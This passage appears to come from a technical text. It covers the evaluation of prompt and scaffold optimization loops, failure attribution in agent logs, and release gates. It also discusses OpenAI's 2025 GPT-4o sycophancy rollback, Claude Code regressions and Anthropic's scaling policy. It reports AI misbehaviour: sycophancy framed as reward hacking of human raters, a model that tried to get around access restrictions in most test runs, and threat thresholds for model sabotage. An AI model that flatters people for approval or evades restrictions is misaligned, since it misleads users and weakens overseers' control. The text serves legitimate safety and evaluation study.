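A loop also gets many tries at its tasks, and extra tries raise the score even if the system stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scaffold editing with plain repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With five attempts per task and access to the tests, repeated attempts solved 82.0% on average. The edited scaffold solved 69.7%, barely more than the original's 67.6%. Counting a task as solved if any of the loop's five attempts passed makes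 the comparison fairer, but the loop still solved only 79.0%.

They then edited the scaffold on 45 tasks, chose the version that scored best on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. Across three models, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the edits. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but the result is poor evidence for a reusable improvement.

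The same approach worked much better on long, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover each game's rules, letting the agent edit its scaffold while playing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents had the same limit on actions with or without editing, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback. But each scaffold was adapted to a single game, so the result doesn't show that the edits would help on other games.

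### Checking progress on untouched cases

The simplest remedy is to score the starting version and the current one on cases the loop has never used. Hu and Tang did this with 64 new cases for 151 runs that had each used 16 cases for selection. The gains the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. Scoring on new cases removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points. Each check took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had already used for selection.

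An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain was 6.2. Using 128 cases reduces it to 4.4, and measuring gains of a few points takes a few hundred cases. A small check is also less useful for a loop with a large selection set. With 256 selection cases, the loop's own report had a typical error of 4.7 points, smaller than that of the 64-case check.

Shrinking the reported gains requires no extra evaluations and removed nearly all of the average bias. But it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks, so the typical error was still 10.7 points. Shrinking also can't remove luck that all the candidates share.

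*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate check called SIREN. After the search ends, SIREN freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases in two. It uses one part to set a weight for each prompt and the other to measure performance, then averages the results over many splits. This estimates how well the selection rule will do on new cases, with a margin of error. However, if two prompts score 80% and 60%, the default setting gives them weights of 55% and 45%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average. A team that plans to use only its best prompt would need a setting that puts more weight on the top scorer.

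Statisticians studied the problem of reusing test data long before these loops existed. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which reports each result from the training data unless the held-out result differs by more than a slightly randomized threshold. Each report therefore reveals little about the held-out cases. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, much like Hamm and Zhang's rule of one standard error. Hu and Tang tested neither method. Both need a margin larger than the noise. With 16 cases, that margin would probably be more than 10 points, so both methods are better suited to loops with hundreds of cases.

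## Finding what to fix: written feedback in GEPA and tracing agent failures

An overall score doesn't show an engineer what to change in a system. The support assistant's score of 81% could come from 19 failures on refunds or 19 on deliveries, which would need different edits. Scores by category show where the failures are, and the failed outputs show what went wrong in each case. Error messages often point to a cause. An execution trace, the full log of a run, also shows the steps that led to the failure, but traces can be very long.

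Raw traces can be more useful for finding what to fix than model-written summaries of them. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an agent rewrites another system's scaffold, and the paper compares three versions of that agent on text classification. One saw only the scores of earlier attempts, one also saw model-written summaries, and one could read the raw traces. Adding summaries to the scores barely changed one accuracy measure (from 34.6 to 34.9) and lowered another from 41.3 to 38.7. The version with raw traces did substantially better than both. A likely reason is that the summarizer has to decide what matters before anyone knows what caused the failure.

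Wang and Kong noticed something similar in their pilot runs. When the prompt included only lists of missing items, their 8-billion-parameter proposer kept suggesting the same vague fix for more than ten rounds. This stopped once the prompt also included one failing output word for word.

Their later runs make this less clear. In three of them, the proposer was given only a summary of its earlier attempts and their results, without any failing outputs. Those runs finished at an average of 1.69 out of 2, compared with 1.73 for runs with only failing outputs and 1.59 for runs with both. Rescoring the same prompt could change its score by 0.3 to 0.4, so the three averages are indistinguishable. A record of failed attempts may be enough to stop a weak model from repeating them.

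### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, the prompt optimizer that Hu and Tang tested, relies on written feedback. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems with one or more components, each with its own prompt. One component might write search queries, for example, while another answers the question. GEPA splits the training cases into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats these steps until its budget runs out:

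1. It picks one of the candidate systems found so far and one component to rewrite. The components take turns.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback cases and records the traces.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each run, along with text such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
4. A language model reads the component's prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
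5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and drops it if the average score hasn't improved.
6. A version that has improved joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation case.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set.

Many graders already produce the text in step 3, then discard it. When a program fails to compile, for instance, the grader gets a detailed error message but returns only a score of 0. Feedback from outside the model is valuable because models are poor at checking themselves. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models that tried to correct their own work without outside evidence failed to improve it or made it worse.

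GEPA chooses a candidate to build on by comparing scores on each validation case separately, rather than by taking the best average. It keeps the candidates that have the highest score on at least one case, then drops any candidate if another scores at least as high on every case and higher on at least one. It picks at random from the rest, with each candidate's chance proportional to the number of cases on which it has the highest score.

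Suppose prompt A passes validation cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B passes 2 and 3, and prompt C passes 3 and 4. GEPA drops B because A passes both of B's cases and also case 1. A is among the best on three cases and C on two, so GEPA builds on A 60% of the time and on C 40%. A loop that always built on the prompt with the best average score would start from A and might never produce a prompt that passes case 4.

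With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average. A version that always built on the best candidate gained 6.1, and one that kept the top four gained 5.1. All three rewrote prompts the same way, so about half of GEPA's gain depended on how it chose which candidate to rewrite.

### A diagnosis and the edit it produced

HotpotQA's questions require information from multiple articles, so the system searches more than once. The component that writes the second search query started with only the instruction "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Here, `summary_1` is a summary of what the first search found.

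According to the prompt that GEPA developed for GPT-4.1 Mini, the first search often covers only one of the things the question depends on, and the missing documents tend to be about something that the summary mentions but the question doesn't. The component should therefore search for the missing person, place or topic by name rather than paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should be something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

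An engineer could have written most of this after reading a few failures. But the Madeira example almost certainly comes directly from a feedback case, and it will help with very few other questions.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like DAPO, trains a model on the differences in score between its answers to the same question. GRPO gets no written feedback. It used 24,000 runs of the system on every task:

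| Task, with Qwen3 8B | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Runs budgeted for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
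| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, with a sixth as many runs. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, but that test has only 30 problems and the gap is about two of them. A prompt can supply missing instructions but probably can't add much mathematical skill.

The comparison favours GEPA by limiting reinforcement learning to 24,000 runs. Reinforcement learning projects often use far more, sometimes hundreds of thousands, so it's unclear which method would do better with many more runs. The result is still a strong reason to try GEPA first when runs are slow or expensive.

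The comparison between GEPA and GRPO is weaker evidence for written feedback itself, because GEPA changes prompts and GRPO changes weights. TextGrad, another optimizer that edits prompts using written feedback, gained 6.1 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, while GEPA gained 12.2. TextGrad barely beat MIPROv2, which relies mainly on overall scores and gained 5.6. The *Meta-Harness* comparison isolates the effect of detailed feedback better.

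GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates on the validation set and choose which to keep. To diagnose failures, it needed only 79 to 737 runs on feedback cases before reaching its best result on each task. The lessons in its prompts also seem to be more about the tasks than about one model's quirks, since prompts developed with Qwen3 8B and used unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini raised that model's average by 9 points.

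### Locating the failure in a long log

GEPA rewrites components in turn, so it doesn't need to identify which one caused a failure. As a result, many rewrites go to components that were working fine. Failure attribution is meant to avoid this by finding the agent and step responsible.

For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest one that caused the failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

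Errors often surface long after they happen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which one agent makes a planning error, a second acts reasonably on the faulty plan, and a third exposes the problem when it runs a check. A judge that attributes the failure to the last visible error would blame the third agent, even though it did its job.

Results on this benchmark, called Who&When, have improved considerably since 2025. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the error. *FALAT* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to guide the search. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvo-RSI*, ran an improvement loop that turned a model with 9 billion parameters into a specialist. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29:

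| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| *FALAT*, best version | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| CoEvo-RSI | 62.2% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 29.3% |

The figures for the GPT and Claude models come from Zheng and colleagues and correspond to whole numbers of logs, out of 63 short and 28 long ones. This implies that Opus 4.8 found the decisive step in only one more long log than Opus 5. Even the best model missed the decisive step in nearly half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones.

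A near miss can still help an engineer, who will probably read the surrounding steps. *DeFA* (2026) found that judges working through the logs step by step identified the exact step 22% to 27% of the time and came within three steps 59% to 61% of the time. But a random guess in a nine-step log would land within three steps of the error 63% of the time if the error were equally likely to be at any step. Near misses are more informative on long logs, where *FALAT* came within five steps up to 53% of the time. A random guess in a 29-step log would do so about 34% of the time.

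Models may also detect more than they report. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to find the failing step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe identified the step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods identified it in 14%. They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it. That may be right, but some of the probe's advantage may come from learning where errors usually occur, since it was trained on logs with the errors marked and the prompted model wasn't.

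Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of failure. *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error, so the faulty step is known. In Su and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-Max found that step in 72% of these runs but in only 12% of the long Who&When logs. Injected errors are probably easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own, so a team should test an attribution method on its own agent's failures before relying on it.

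### What an unreliable diagnosis is good for

A wrong diagnosis does less harm than a faulty gate. If a judge attributes a failure to the wrong component, the proposer wastes a round on a useless edit, which a sound gate will probably reject but a weak one may accept.

Totals over many failures can be informative even when the individual attributions are poor. Suppose one of four components causes 70 out of 100 failures and the others cause 10 each. A judge names the right component 54% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. It will blame the first component about 42 times and each of the others about 19 times, so the engineer can still tell which one to fix first.

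This works only if the judge's mistakes are spread across components. If its wrong attributions tend to go to the component that runs the final check, that component will get about 47 of the 100 attributions and top the list. Reading a few dozen failures by hand should reveal this bias.

### Measuring a weakness and training on it

A fixed rule can measure some weaknesses directly. Su and colleagues' loop changes both an agent's model and its scaffold, and the two can drift apart. The model might write its tool calls in XML after the scaffold has switched to JSON, for instance, and the scaffold will then reject calls that are otherwise correct. To catch this, the loop computes

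mismatch rate = (model turns that break an interface rule) / (all model turns).

A turn counts as a violation if the model calls a tool that isn't available, produces malformed output or otherwise breaks the scaffold's format. For each new scaffold, the loop looks for an earlier version of the model, or a blend of several, that performs well with it and has a low mismatch rate. The model then trains on its own successful runs with that scaffold.

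On the long Who&When logs, this raised the model's accuracy at identifying the agent at fault from 37.9% to 68.4%, and at identifying the faulty step from 15.5% to 29.3%. On TraceElephant, another attribution benchmark, agent accuracy rose from 25.6% to 70.8% and step accuracy from 4.1% to 28.9%. Neither benchmark was part of the training or selection data. However, ordinary reinforcement learning with the original scaffold found the right step more often than the loop did on two of the four benchmarks, including TraceElephant, where one such method reached 38.4%.

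The mismatch rate is useful as feedback but would make a poor gate, because an agent can follow every formatting rule and still blame the wrong step. When Su and colleagues changed only the scaffold, the rate exceeded 1% in eight of ten rounds, compared with at most 0.22% for the full loop. When they trained only the model, the rate stayed near zero, but step accuracy on the short logs never rose above 35%.

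### Keeping diagnostic cases away from the gate

The more information a proposer has about the test cases, the more easily it can fit a prompt to those particular cases. A prompt that contains the Madeira query will do well on one HotpotQA question without doing better on the rest. If that question also helps decide whether to keep the prompt, the score will overstate the prompt's improvement.

GEPA mostly avoids the problem because the model that rewrites the prompts reads only feedback cases, and the validation cases supply only scores. The small batch in step 5 is an exception, because GEPA tests the new prompt on the same cases the model has just read, but passing that test only gets the prompt into the pool. GEPA picks the winning prompt by its validation scores, so those scores still overstate its gain, as Hu and Tang measured.

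*HERO* (2026) followed a similar plan when it tested the *Meta-Harness* method on programming tasks. The proposer worked from 50 or 100 diagnosis examples, a larger pool was used to select which scaffold to keep, and the final evaluation cases were held out.

Other loops are less careful and use the same cases to diagnose failures and to decide which version to keep. PROCTOR's critic reads the cases that its gate uses, and CoEvo-RSI for failure attribution uses one validation set of 200 cases for both steps. CoEvo-RSI's reported results come from separate benchmarks, so the reuse doesn't inflate them, but the loop may have kept some versions that only suited those 200 cases.

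If the support team sets aside 30 of its 100 cases for diagnosis, the gate has only 70 left, and the standard error of a paired comparison rises from 3.9 points to about 4.6. This loss of precision is usually worth accepting, because a more precise comparison is little use if the prompt already contains some of the answers. The team can offset part of the loss by replacing the gate's cases from time to time, as Hamm and Zhang do, and using the retired ones for diagnosis.

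Feedback and selection can use the same tasks when those are the only tasks that need solving. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA this way, to write fast code for AMD's AI processors. The user wants the finished code, so it doesn't matter whether the prompts would work on other tasks. Compiler errors helped the system find the relevant passages in technical manuals. GPT-4o's own code used 4.3% of the processor's vector capacity on average, even with up to ten rounds of revision, and GEPA raised this to 30.5%.

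## A product release that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a live trial had liked it. Fixed rules can't check much of what makes a conversation good, so companies that release chatbots also compare versions on real users and ask expert testers for their impressions.

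The fault, called sycophancy, is a form of reward hacking in which the judges are people. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit those judges' quirks instead of improving its answers.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explains what happened, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a much fuller explanation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

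### A new reward from user ratings

OpenAI refines its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several weighted reward signals to score each answer on qualities such as correctness and safety.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

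Changing the weights of the reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

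OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report a test that removed one change at a time in either of its accounts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who investigated the update blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. User ratings were therefore probably the main cause, but it is unclear how much the other changes contributed.

### What OpenAI knew before launch

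Engineers had produced many versions of the update. The handful with the highest intelligence and safety scores went into an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. A version called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence when it decided whether to launch:

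| Signal | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Live comparison | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked the update |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |

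None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But their work hadn't become part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The sources disagree about how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the company apparently had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

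### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

The experts' objection had no score or pass mark, and it could not formally block a launch under the release process. Only the safety evaluations could, and even the tests for hallucination and deception were mostly used to track progress. The live results also mattered commercially, because the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

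The tests all missed the same fault, excessive flattery, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. A larger live test wouldn't have helped. If 55% of 10,000 comparisons favour the new version, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the preference is certainly real, but the result doesn't show whether users preferred better answers or more flattering ones.

User approval failed both as a training signal and as a test for release. During training, it rewarded the model for agreeable answers. It then helped HH beat the other versions in the live comparison, and OpenAI decided to launch HH because of it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably get more of them in a live test, whether or not it has become more useful. ReST's reward model had a similar double role. Testing HH on new people offered little protection, because they could like flattery too.

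In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people tire of flattery, but return visits would be a poor measure of satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day while it reinforced their delusions, and they would count as satisfied under a usage metric.

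### The rollback and the version it restored

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

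The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding.

A rollback can only restore the quality of the version it returns to. Comparing HH only with GG would also have understated how far the model had drifted. Hamm and Zhang's starting-version anchor would have helped only if there had been a score for sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch tests didn't include.

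### The new release rule

In its May account, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality can block a launch. Qualitative evidence is enough, even when the live comparison looks good.
- Spot checks by expert testers count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
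- Sycophancy tests become part of the launch process, alongside better offline evaluations and live comparisons.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The first promise seems to conflict with the advice to let code alone decide whether a change passes. HH would have passed under that rule, because every score the code could have used was good. The two are compatible if people can block a release that passes the automated tests but can't approve one that fails them. A mistaken veto delays an improvement, whereas the mistaken launch of HH affected a product with 500 million weekly users.

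However, one correct warning doesn't show that expert testers are reliable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers disliked an update that turned out fine. A record of testers' objections and what happened afterwards would help show how much weight to give those objections.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

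OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives the clearest evidence of change. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In an early comparison on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

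The live result is more convincing because it measures sycophancy directly, in ordinary conversations. But both comparisons use GPT-4o as the baseline, so part of the improvement may come from starting with an unusually sycophantic model.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether a different grader produced the test results. If the same grader was used for both, GPT-5 could have learned forms of sycophancy that the grader misses, and the tests would have missed them too. The system card shows that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but it gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether a bad score would have stopped the launch.

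OpenAI's later tests cover related harms. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced a test of emotional reliance, and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which a simulated user responds to the model. In August 2026, *GPT-5.6* reported both kinds of test for ChatGPT's new default models but had no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the problem has come back.

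In the August 2026 release, OpenAI also gave live results more weight than a worse offline score. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable answers roughly tripled. OpenAI launched the model anyway because live experiments hadn't shown an increase in undesirable answers. It said it would keep monitoring for such answers and investigate why the two results differed.

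This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The live experiments tested for the harmful behaviour itself, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult. The new model also scored higher than the default models used before the June 2026 update, whose scores ranged from 81.6% to 85.2%.

But a live test can miss a rise in rare failures. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations with the old version goes badly, and each version handles 100,000 conversations. The old version would have about 10 failures, and a new version that fails 50% more often would have about 15, a difference that could easily be luck. OpenAI gave no sample size for its live experiments, so it's hard to know how reassuring the results are.

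By September 2026, some behaviour tests could block a model's use inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests and a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI built at least two of these tests after training had finished, so it could not have used their scores as a reward. In one of them, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around warnings and access restrictions in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The tests mainly concern agents that exceed their permissions, so they don't show whether an expert's unease about a chatbot's personality would now stop a launch.

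The commercial pressure has continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### A gate with five requirements

A release gate can prevent a strong result on one measure from making up for a weak result on another. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes such a gate for an internal assistant that answers questions about marketing data. The gate has five requirements:

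| Dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% |
| Research conversations that keep their earlier context | At least 90% |
| 95th percentile of response time | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers needing outside evidence that cite a source | At least 80% |

A build that meets all five required values gets the decision PROMOTE. If any score falls below 70% of its required value (56% for citations), the decision is ROLLBACK, which rejects the build. Smaller shortfalls lead to HOLD, and engineers investigate before deciding. A HOLD would have suited HH, whose testers had a concern but no number to support it.

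Over four weeks, the gate ran 38 times across more than 20 internal releases. It rejected the first two builds it tested and promoted the other 36. Both rejected builds had completed 100% of their tasks but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Those two scores average 75%, and a gate that measured only task completion and speed would have accepted both builds.

Maiorano concludes that citation coverage is the best indicator of severe regressions. Two rejections at the start are weak evidence for this, and the comparison is circular because a build counts as a severe failure if the full gate rejected it. The results also provide little evidence about how useful the other requirements are, since every build scored 100% on keeping context and the gate never issued a HOLD.

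The paper's simplified code also has a mistake that shows how a deterministic rule can go wrong. The code treats low values as bad for every measure, including response time, so it would reject a build for answering in eight seconds. The logged decisions show that the real gate didn't do this.

The required scores stayed fixed, but the test set grew from 59 to 133 cases as the team added new failures and adversarial questions. Task completion fell slightly over the period, probably because the tests got harder. A fixed subset of old cases would have let the team check whether the assistant had also got worse.

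### What the checks and the judge each missed

Maiorano also compared the automated checks with a model-based judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 60 answers, 40 that had passed the checks and 20 that had failed. Maiorano did not give the judge the results of the checks.

The judge accepted 13 of the 20 failures. Nine of those had taken too long, and the other four involved the wrong internal route or a fault in extracting the measurements. None of these problems was visible in the text. The judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed, all for faults the checks had missed. Some broke off early or invented product features, and others gave a generic reply or used the wrong language.

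Two people rated the same answers, and their ratings suggest that the checks measure little of how good an answer looks to a reader. The reported agreement figures imply that the second rater accepted 90% of the answers that had passed and 90% of those that had failed. The first rater accepted 85% of the passes and 70% of the failures. Much of this is to be expected, because the raters couldn't see how long an answer had taken.

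The raters also rejected fewer of the passing answers (six and four) than the judge did (nine). Some of the judge's rejections may therefore have been too strict, although people can easily miss an invented feature.

Even with the judge added, this gate might well have accepted HH, because requiring every score to pass only helps if one of the scores measures the fault. The criteria were whether an answer addresses the question, avoids made-up facts and stays within safe boundaries, and a flattering answer can often meet all three.

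### Claude Code's regressions in 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | What the tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much faster answers |
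| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | No problem |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | No regression in several weeks of testing |

For the first problem, the tests showed a small loss of quality, which Anthropic wrongly assumed users would accept in exchange for speed.

The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier choices. The change got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce.

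The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt, only after complaints. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it was probably a real effect and not the kind of chance result that turns up when many evaluations are run. As with the GPT-4o update, the harm came from a combination of changes, which is a good reason to test the complete release as well as each part.

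Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less capable also get a longer trial and a gradual rollout, and more employees use the public version. A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that no test covers, if someone notices them in time.

The first complaints in March were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty with three infrastructure bugs in August 2025. Specific feedback, including examples that its engineers could reproduce, finally helped Anthropic find the 2026 problems. OpenAI's average ratings had hidden a fault, but a reproducible example can lead engineers to one even if most users are satisfied.

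## Safety thresholds for releasing frontier models: Anthropic's policy

AI companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or could take over most of a company's research. Unlike in an ordinary product test, a high score makes the model harder to release, because the company then needs stronger safeguards and may have to hold the model back.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could still release it once the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

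A weak test does more harm when it is used to decide whether a model is safe to release. A clumsy prompt in a coding test may cause a team to miss an improvement, but in a weapons test it can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by giving it several attempts, as a determined attacker would. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques like this, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely.

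### Four thresholds in the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. The policy is voluntary and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What crosses it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards, such as filters, access controls and security against theft of the model |
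| New types of chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need | Extend equally strong safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Sabotage by the model | A widely used model with sensitive access could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk |
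| Automated research | Models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, do ambitious security research and get an outside review |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and ASL-3 is a package of safeguards that Anthropic first used in 2025.

Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks, for example, that once research is automated, a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

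Crossing a threshold no longer blocks a release automatically. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for accepting the risks depends heavily on other companies' models being risky too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

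Anthropic has committed to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. It may also choose to pause at any time.

### Three years of revisions

Anthropic's thresholds move when the company rewrites them:

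| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first version |
| October 2024 | It drops an automatic trigger for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, and adds a threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | It splits the research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress |
| May 14, 2025 | It no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
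| May 22, 2025 | It activates ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| February 24, 2026 | It rewrites the policy and separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
| April 2, 2026 | It specifies that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| May 26, 2026 | It revises the threshold for new types of weapons |
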